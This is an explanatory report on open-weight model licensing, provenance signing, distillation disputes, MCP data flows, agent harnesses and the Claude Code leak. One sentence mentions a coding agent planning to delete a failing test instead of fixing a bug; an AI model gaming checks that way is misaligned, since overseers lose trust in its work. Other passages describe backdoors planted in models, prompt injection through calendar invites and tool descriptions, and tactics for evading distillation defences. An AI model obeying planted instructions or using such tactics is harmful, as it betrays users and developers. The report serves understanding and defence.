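Kimi K2.5's public licence requires products with more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor's revenue was well above that level. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had permission to use the model, but did not say whether the partnership replaced the duty to give visible credit. Without the stray identifier, users might not have known to ask about permission or credit.

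Open-weight licences vary widely, and Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) warns companies that many developers write their own. Some licence requirements are much easier to check than others.

| Demand | Example | What the developer needs in order to detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the legal notices when passing on copies | Apache 2.0 | The redistributed files |
| Give recipients the original agreement | Gemma | The files, and proof that they descend from Gemma |
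| No commercial use | CC BY-NC | Evidence of which model a paid product runs |
| No sexually explicit chatbots | Gemma | Sight of the chatbot's output, and proof that it runs on Gemma |
| Visible credit above a revenue threshold | Kimi K2.5 | The identity of the base model and the company's revenue |
| Separate agreement above a revenue threshold | Kimi K3 | The same, for the whole corporate group |

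Revenue thresholds target large, visible companies with money to lose in court, which are the ones a developer has the best chance of holding to a contract. Bans on harmful uses are harder to enforce because they are aimed partly at people who may be anonymous and run the model in private. A licence can give the developer grounds to sue such users, but it doesn't help the developer find them. Some developers set very few conditions. Z.AI, for example, released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, with no limits on commercial use and no registration.

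Some companies want technical enforcement as well. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside isolated hardware. The developer ships encrypted weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only after the customer's machine proves, with signed measurements from its chips, that it is running the approved software. The developer can withdraw access later. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can fake that proof, and researchers have shown physical attacks on such chips. The system suits models that a developer delivers to chosen customers, but it cannot protect weights that anyone can download unencrypted.

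### Knowing which model one has

A hospital that downloads a compressed version of a well-known model from an unfamiliar account needs to know whether the file came from that model and how it has been changed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification, sometimes across several countries. Any participant can introduce harmful behaviour, and it is hard to tell afterwards who was responsible.

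Adding a hidden behaviour to a model takes few resources. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model was working as a coding agent, a trigger made it disclose the project's passwords and keys. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such behaviour unless they include the trigger.

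Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes both attacks and a joint paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Scovetta (2026) announced the paper for Microsoft on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because testing can show how a file behaves but not what it is. It recommends using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file received matches the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, the paper advises companies to record its integrity as an open risk, but does not tell them to reject the model.

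To sign a model, the publisher runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The publisher then lists the fingerprints in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The adopter recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. NVIDIA signs models this way before adding them to its catalogue, and one signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer. Staff from Google, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and other companies contributed to a shared specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, which Maruseac (2025) presented that June.

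A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the files since the holder of a particular key signed them. The adopter still has to know whose key it is, which is difficult if the publisher issued its own certificate. The signature also doesn't show that the original was safe, because a developer can knowingly or unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

Signatures also do not carry over to modified versions of a model. Fine-tuning, merging or quantizing a model changes its files, so the original fingerprints no longer match, and whoever made the changes has to sign the new version. In a family like Granite's, a user of a fifth-generation model would need a signed record from every earlier step to trace it back to IBM. Customers of a hosted product cannot check signatures at all because they never receive the model files. Composer 2's users, for example, receive only answers from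 Cursor's service.

Where no such record exists, researchers try to infer a model's parent from the model itself. Horwitz and colleagues compare weights, so they need the weight files of both models. *LLM DNA* (2025) instead compares how models function. It placed Microsoft's Orca 2 close to Vicuna, a chatbot from another group, although Hugging Face did not document their shared lineage.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also tries to establish which model came first, using the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the examples it trained on. If one person fine-tunes a model on medical questions and another then builds on the result, the second person's model should keep some of that increase. The first person's model should show no similar increase on the second person's training data. A company that pays a contractor to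 fine-tune a model could use such a test to check which model the contractor started from.

Knowing which base model a product was built on also helps when a security flaw comes to light. Attack prompts that researchers develop against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models, so an adopter who knows the base model can tell which warnings to take seriously. The adopter may have little other protection. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that companies running open weights themselves may have no provider that has agreed to cover their losses if the model's output infringes someone's rights or causes harm.

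## Copying a closed model through its outputs

Even if a company never releases its model's weights, a competitor can train another model on the text it sends to customers. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. For example, anyone who collected enough of Composer 2's answers could have used them to train another model in some of the same skills. The student's developer needs a starting model, computing power and, if the teacher is closed, a way to send it requests.

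Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, and how much they gain.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

Before a language model picks its next token, it calculates a probability for every token it knows. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match that whole list. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise the divergence between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q:

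D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v, and the result is zero only if the two lists agree. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and treat each city's name as one token. The teacher gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, while the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10:

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.23

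The student model can learn from the teacher model's list of probabilities which answer is right and how plausible each wrong one is. Developers often flatten the teacher's and student's lists first, by dividing both models' raw scores by a number called the temperature, so that small probabilities count for more.

A chatbot's customer sees only the token that the model picked. Training on such text is ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises a different quantity:

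L = −Σ ln q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. If the teacher answers "Canberra", the student's loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, and training raises the probability of that word. Averaged over many sampled answers, this loss equals the divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so both methods train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Training on text is slower because the teacher would answer "Melbourne" only about once in 50 tries, and a copier would need hundreds of queries to estimate that probability. The full list gives it in one query.

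Commercial APIs do not expose the model's probability for every possible next token. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and concludes that what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data. Some APIs have returned scores for a few of the most likely tokens, but distillation in its original sense needs many more. Open weights remove this limit, because anyone running Kimi K3 on their own machines can read every probability.

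Training on a model's text outputs alone can still transfer a lot of its ability to another model. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it also used R1's outputs to fine-tune several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this fine-tuning takes around 4 billion tokens and compares the results on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and hard science questions (GPQA).

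| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

One pass over 4 billion tokens with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations by the training rule used earlier. That costs around 1,600 dollars at the speed and rental price assumed for GPT-2, excluding the cost of generating the examples. DeepSeek also had the advantage of owning the teacher and seeing everything it wrote. The method has limits, since the smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but well under half of it on AIME.

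Besides collecting example answers from a stronger model, a copier can extract its step-by-step reasoning, have it remove errors and duplicates from a dataset, or have it grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes these three uses.

Copying a closed model through its outputs can require only a small amount of text. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

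### The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they generated over 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
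| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use and agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than one per cent. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

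Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical signs. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. But it published only totals, descriptions and an approximation of one prompt, not the logs or account records, so outsiders could not check the attribution. Lambert noted that Anthropic didn't say whether the requests had come through the API, the chat app or its coding tool. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune the next day, included no reply from any of the three companies. A lawsuit against them might have brought the evidence before a court, but Anthropic had not announced one.

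According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic in September accused five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported this. Researchers cited in Shen's (2026) South China Morning Post article, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected that nobody had produced evidence.

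Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim about K3 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's original three, and listed the American models that each had used. Parts of the list are hard to accept as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

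Outsiders can look for signs of distillation in the finished model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* proposes two tests: whether a model contradicts itself about its own identity, and how closely its answers resemble another model's. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran a statistical analysis of the first kind on Moonshot's K3. He found that K3 gave its name as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider, a Russian-language news site. K3's training data therefore probably included text from Claude, but the analysis cannot show how that text got there. Moonshot could have collected it from the internet, where chatbot answers are common, or from another company's dataset.

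### Why developers hide reasoning traces

A reasoning trace helps people check a model's work. Someone who gets a wrong answer to a tax question can look for the mistaken step in the calculation, and a company supervising a coding agent may notice from its trace that it plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Traces can be inaccurate, but an overseer without one has less evidence to work with.

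The same text makes excellent training data. In the fine-tuning formula above, the student learns from every token of the teacher's output. A 5,000-token trace before a ten-token answer provides 500 times as many tokens to learn from as the answer does, and they include the method as well as the result. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reviews Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and describes step-by-step reasoning as the main target because it is the most expensive ability to build.

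OpenAI hid the raw traces of its reasoning models from the start and showed users summaries instead. It later accused DeepSeek of extracting the traces. Google at first showed Gemini's traces, then hid them after outside researchers had begun to build on them. Lambert thinks Google probably feared distillation. Google and Anthropic both switched to summaries in 2025. A summary gives the general line of reasoning but can leave out the step a user wanted to check. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still trying to keep the full traces from copiers, and Hindustan Times reports that they moved to end an exploit, found in August, that had exposed them.

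Open-weight developers gain little by hiding traces, because anyone who runs the model can read them. Moonshot's hosted service also returns K3's trace to the customer's software. Researchers can therefore study complete traces from a leading model more easily with K3 than with Claude or GPT.

Hiding a model's reasoning trace does not fully protect it. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The resulting explanation may differ from the hidden trace, but a student model can still be trained on it. Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's traces as well. A model that refused all such requests could not explain to a pupil how to solve an equation.

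### Detecting distillation and spoiling the data

Each request in a distillation campaign can look harmless. In Anthropic's sample prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning, which many real analysts might want. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the agencies' advisory, such as nonstop use and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately.

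No single company sees all of a copier's requests, because a customer can reach Claude through Anthropic, through a cloud company such as Amazon, or through a routing service that spreads requests over several hosts. As CNAS points out, Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their inputs and outputs with the companies that developed the models. This protects a hospital's records, but it also stops Anthropic from looking for distillers among those customers. In China, resellers known as transfer stations act as another intermediary, sending requests through borrowed accounts and foreign servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), some copiers avoid needing an account by buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

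The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore also advise developers to make outputs less useful to copiers. A developer can give a suspected copier correct answers with inconsistent reasoning or varying style, limit how deeply the model reasons, or switch the account to a weaker model without notice. Copiers have adapted to this too, and the agencies describe systems that check the quality of harvested answers to detect such countermeasures.

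These defences also affect honest customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector flags 95 per cent of the distillers and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 22,800 distillers and 9,760 honest customers, so about three in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. If the provider secretly gives flagged accounts worse answers, these customers can't appeal, and a researcher among them may publish test results for a different model from the one they paid to use.

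Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it doubts that the effect will last. It has begun charging for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation, and Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in an earlier attempt to curb distillation, Anthropic put hidden code in its programming tool, Claude Code, to track users' locations, then withdrew it after critics called it an invasion of everyone's privacy.

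### How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. The three agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

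The February accusations involved enough text to make a difference, at least for Moonshot and MiniMax. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the two companies' combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team, which included him, used 20 billion tokens in a comparable fine-tuning dataset. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Quantity is only a rough guide, because outputs from a stronger model sometimes make the model trained on them worse, and developers have to experiment to find out which ones help.

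In its newsletter, Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation cuts the computation a developer needs severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. That would narrow the gap in resources without closing it, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. On a single benchmark, distillation can seem to more than make up for that difference, but the gain shrinks across a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best fully open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

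The main reason to doubt that copying could do more is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model has to learn from its own attempts at problems. A developer at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled text mostly gives a model a better starting point for this stage, and that the largest gains come afterwards. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without starter examples. This worked, though it was less efficient and the model's output was a little odd.

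This is good evidence that Chinese developers would not stall if they lost access to American models. It is weaker evidence that they have gained little from that access, because reinforcement learning also needs problems and a way to grade answers. A stronger model can supply both, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation, China's lag behind American AI could almost double. Hindustan Times puts the current lag at three to six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones. This second estimate covers much more than distillation, including published research, stolen secrets and techniques that American companies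 have already proved. If both estimates are roughly right, distillation saves Chinese developers some months, but accounts for only part of the benefit of following.

Measuring directly how much distillation helps would require training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model. CNAS instead argues that well-run companies would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. That is a fair reason to think it helps, but it doesn't show by how much.

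Sources disagree about whether a distilled model can match or overtake the original. A White House memorandum of 23 April stated that models built from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Lambert mentions a case within Anthropic, whose mid-sized Sonnet model was at one time ahead of the larger Opus. He thinks this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus. But a company that relies mainly on distillation has to wait for somebody else's next model. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites Chinese press reports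 that he thought distillation would at best keep closing the gap with the leaders, and that truly surpassing them this way would be difficult.

### The dispute over permitted use

OpenAI and Anthropic contractually restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, but distillation itself is not illegal, as Reuters notes. CNAS argues that the way these campaigns gained access could be criminal under American law, since using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised access to a computer. Those laws would not obviously cover a company that opens an account in its own name and trains on the answers.

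In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter mainly defends open-weight models, but the signatories also describe distillation as a widely used technique for improving and testing models, and as part of a long tradition of building on earlier technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than sweeping restrictions on distillation.

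Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered within days on Anthropic's website. He agreed with the signatories about targeted remedies and said he did not want a ban on open weights. He wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, because it needs much less computing power than training from scratch and so lets Chinese developers partly evade the limits on chip sales. He said it could bring them to within a few months of the United States, but did not claim that it could bring them level.

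Both sides oppose some forms of extraction, so they agree more than their argument suggests. The signatories object to unlawful extraction but do not define it, which leaves current law to decide what counts. According to AI Under Heaven, Anthropic wants the law changed and has asked Congress to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal and treat it as severely as breaches of the export controls on chips.

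A law based on scale would have to distinguish a covert copying campaign from a large but ordinary research project. Lambert, writing in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, supports stopping companies that hack or jailbreak APIs, but he thinks the phrase "distillation attack" will give a bad name to a technique that universities and small companies depend on. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Elon Musk told a federal court in 2026 that distillation was "standard practice" in the industry.

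Other critics have little sympathy for companies that trained their own models on other people's work. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. This makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that training on someone else's text without permission is wrong in itself, though it doesn't excuse fake accounts.

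The US government has so far relied mostly on warnings. The April memorandum promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to sell to. The list is poorly suited to this, because the department does not count API access to a model as a controlled item. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers to prohibit sales of API access to named companies.

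The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began sharing information about distillation attempts in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They worry that antitrust law limits how much they can cooperate, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting them if they regularly release capable open-weight models. The institute argues that they keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

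China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese industry. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Government policy encourages distillation for industrial uses but does not tell companies to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins.

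## Connecting a system to other tools through open interfaces and agent code

A company can build on a model by writing software that sends it requests and acts on the replies, without copying the model's weights or training on its answers. An office assistant program, for example, might use services from three companies to read a calendar, find a meeting time with a hosted model and save a draft email. None of the three companies gives away a copy of its system, but they pass the user's data to one another, and each can keep what it receives.

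### One request through the Model Context Protocol

Without a common protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of an assistant with a service. Five assistants and 20 services would need 100 connectors. If they all follow one published protocol, 25 pieces of software are enough, one for each assistant and each service. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is now widely used. Anthropic's competitors support it too, and OpenAI has guides for developers on connecting their own services to ChatGPT through MCP.

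The host is the application the user sees, such as a desktop assistant. A server is a program that offers a service's functions, known as tools, in the protocol's format. The host runs a client for each server to handle messages in both directions. The model only exchanges text with the host and has no direct connection to the calendar.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to find a free hour on Thursday and draft an email offering it to a supplier. The host runs on her laptop and uses a hosted model. When the host starts, each client requests a list of tools from its server. The calendar server returns a name (`list_events`), a plain-language description, and a schema for the inputs, here a start time and an end time. The host sends these descriptions to the model with Ana's request.

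The model first outputs a request to use `list_events` with Thursday's times filled in. The host checks whether Ana has allowed that tool and may ask her to approve the call. The client then passes the call to the server, which fetches the events with an access token that Ana granted earlier. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then outputs a call to the email tool containing the draft.

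| Step | Content | Who sees it and could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Names, descriptions and input formats | Host |
| Request to the model | Ana's words and the tool descriptions | Host, model provider |
| Calendar call | A tool name and two times | Model provider, host, calendar server |
| Calendar result | Thursday's events, perhaps with guests and notes | Calendar server, host |
| Second request to the model | Everything so far, including the events | Host, model provider |
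| Email call | The supplier's address and the draft | Model provider, host, email server |

The host and the model provider receive almost all the data, while the email server receives only the draft. The provider may have promised to delete the data, but the protocol can't enforce that promise. If Ana's company ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no outside model provider would receive any of the data.

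The tool's design also affects how much data leaves the calendar. The assistant needs to know only when Ana is busy, but `list_events` may return a full entry that includes her doctor's name and the reason for the appointment. This is the bundling problem that Trask and colleagues illustrated with a driver's licence. The server's developer can easily fix it here by adding a tool that returns only free and busy times.

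### Auditing and reusing the same data flow

The host can log the name, inputs and result of every call in this exchange. An auditor can then check the log to see whether the assistant requested Thursday's events or the whole year's. If the connection were undocumented, she would first have to work out what the messages meant.

The documentation is just as useful to a developer with a different purpose. Without changing the calendar server, an employer could connect its own software to it and, if it had access to staff calendars, search them for signs of job interviews. Both programs send a valid request for the events between two times, and nothing in the request shows what the data is for. The calendar's owner can limit a token to certain calendars or to reading only, but has to rely on contracts and the law to control how the data is used afterwards.

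Connecting a model to outside services also exposes it to text from strangers. Someone could send Ana an invitation with a note telling the assistant to forward her week's events to another address, and the model might follow it as if it were an instruction from her. A malicious server could hide similar instructions in a tool description. This is a good reason for a host to ask Ana before sending any email, even if it reads her calendar automatically.

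### What an agent harness adds to a model

Ana's host includes a simple agent harness. The harness sends the model its instructions, the tool descriptions and the history, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness checks the permissions, runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends everything again. It repeats this until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can repeat this loop many times while it reads and edits files and runs tests.

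The harness also determines how much a model's output can do. The founder of the website software Drupal points out in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that a model can write a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the agent's permissions and on the access that the computer, network and database allow. A publishing system can likewise block an agent from deleting an article, or make the deletion reversible. These controls work well against an agent's mistakes, but less well against someone who runs their own harness to cause harm, because that person sets its permissions. Other people's systems can still reject the harness's requests.

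Details of the harness can make a large difference to the cost of running an agent. Suppose the first request has 10,000 tokens and each later request adds 2,000. Over 30 requests, the total input is:

30 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 1,170,000 tokens

According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI charges 2 dollars per million input tokens for its GPT-6.2 Sol model, so 1.17 million tokens would cost 2.34 dollars. It charges only 10 cents per million for cached input, meaning text at the start of a request that its system has recently processed. A harness that only adds to the end of the history could reduce the total to about 25 cents, with 68,000 tokens billed at the full price and the rest at the cached price. A harness that puts the current time at the top of every request would lose most of the discount.

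Other developers can learn such techniques from a harness whose code is public. They can also check what data it collects, fix its faults and connect it to a different model. The code doesn't give them the original model's abilities, and Kimi K3's programming scores showed that changing the harness does not always change the results much.

### The exposure of Claude Code's source

Anthropic kept Claude Code's source code private until the end of March 2026, when it accidentally published it. Software companies often compress such code before distributing it, which makes it hard to read, and use a file called a source map to trace errors back to the original. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code source code leaked* (2026) explains that the maps from Anthropic's build tool contain the complete source, including programmers' comments and the system prompts, the model's standing instructions.

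Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included one of these maps. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found it and posted the code, which ran to more than 512,000 lines. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, by Engineer's Codex, reports that Anthropic confirmed the leak and that Boris Cherny, an engineer on the product, attributed it to developer error.

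Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* says that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, disabled over 8,100 repositories within hours in response to copyright notices. Many of those repositories contained no leaked code, according to a developer's post, *Undercover mode, decoy tools, and a 3167-line function*.

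The developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent, to rewrite the harness in Python. On GitHub, he calls the result a "clean-room" rewrite that captures the architecture without copying any proprietary source. In a conventional clean room, one group studies the original and writes a specification, and a second group that has never seen the original writes new code from it. Jin says his session began with "reading the original harness structure", so it lacked that separation. The rewrite may still be lawful, since copyright protects code as written and not the ideas behind it, but the "clean-room" label doesn't establish that. A later version on GitHub, *Claw Code*, is mostly in Rust and carries a notice that it does not claim ownership of the original source.

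The leak gave copiers Anthropic's prompts and harness design, but not Claude's weights. Copiers still need Anthropic's permission to run the harness with Claude, but not with an open-weight model. Kilo found that the biggest Reddit discussion of the leak was among people who run models on their own machines and wanted to build similar agents. Some paying customers also benefited. One Reddit user reported using the code to find and fix a fault that had been wasting tokens. The leak may also have weakened one of Anthropic's defences against distillation, because the code revealed decoy tools meant to frustrate it, and copiers who recognise the decoys can discard them.

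### Which controls remain

Who can stop an agent from working depends on whether it uses a hosted or a downloaded model, but some controls are the same for both.

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the operator's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Access keys | The provider issues and cancels them | The operator issues them to its own users |
| Terms of use | The provider can close an account | The developer can sue under the licence |
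| Records of requests | The provider and the product's builder can keep them | The operator can keep them |
| Model version | The provider decides when it ends | The operator can keep it indefinitely |
| Tool permissions | The product's builder sets them | The operator sets them |
| Access to outside data | The data's owner can cancel a token | The data's owner can cancel a token |

The provider of a hosted model can also cut off a product for reasons unrelated to what its users have done.

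### OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor

SpaceX completed its 60-billion-dollar purchase of Cursor, the maker of Composer 2, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor's code editor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies Twitter and xAI had broken them before. It set the cutoff for 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not supply new models before then, including the forthcoming Astra.

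Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of user traffic, so losing them looked likely to do the company little direct harm. But he also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers who relied on these models had more to lose. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that they could enter their own OpenAI key in the editor, but would have to pay OpenAI separately for their usage.

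Users' own keys would not have covered every feature either. An OpenAI help page lists several that cannot use them, including autocomplete and the agents that run on Cursor's servers. According to a reply in Cursor's *Why is BYOK not available on cloud agents*, the editor attaches the user's key to each request and Cursor never stores it, but an agent on Cursor's servers may keep calling the model for hours after the user has disconnected. Not storing the keys protects them, but it also limits these agents to the models that Cursor supplies.

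European law would not have helped Cursor much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The editor, now called Grok Build, gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). OpenAI says the deal has stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs, and the threat of a cutoff may have helped it get them. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Users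 kept the older models throughout, but for about three months they had to plan for losing them.

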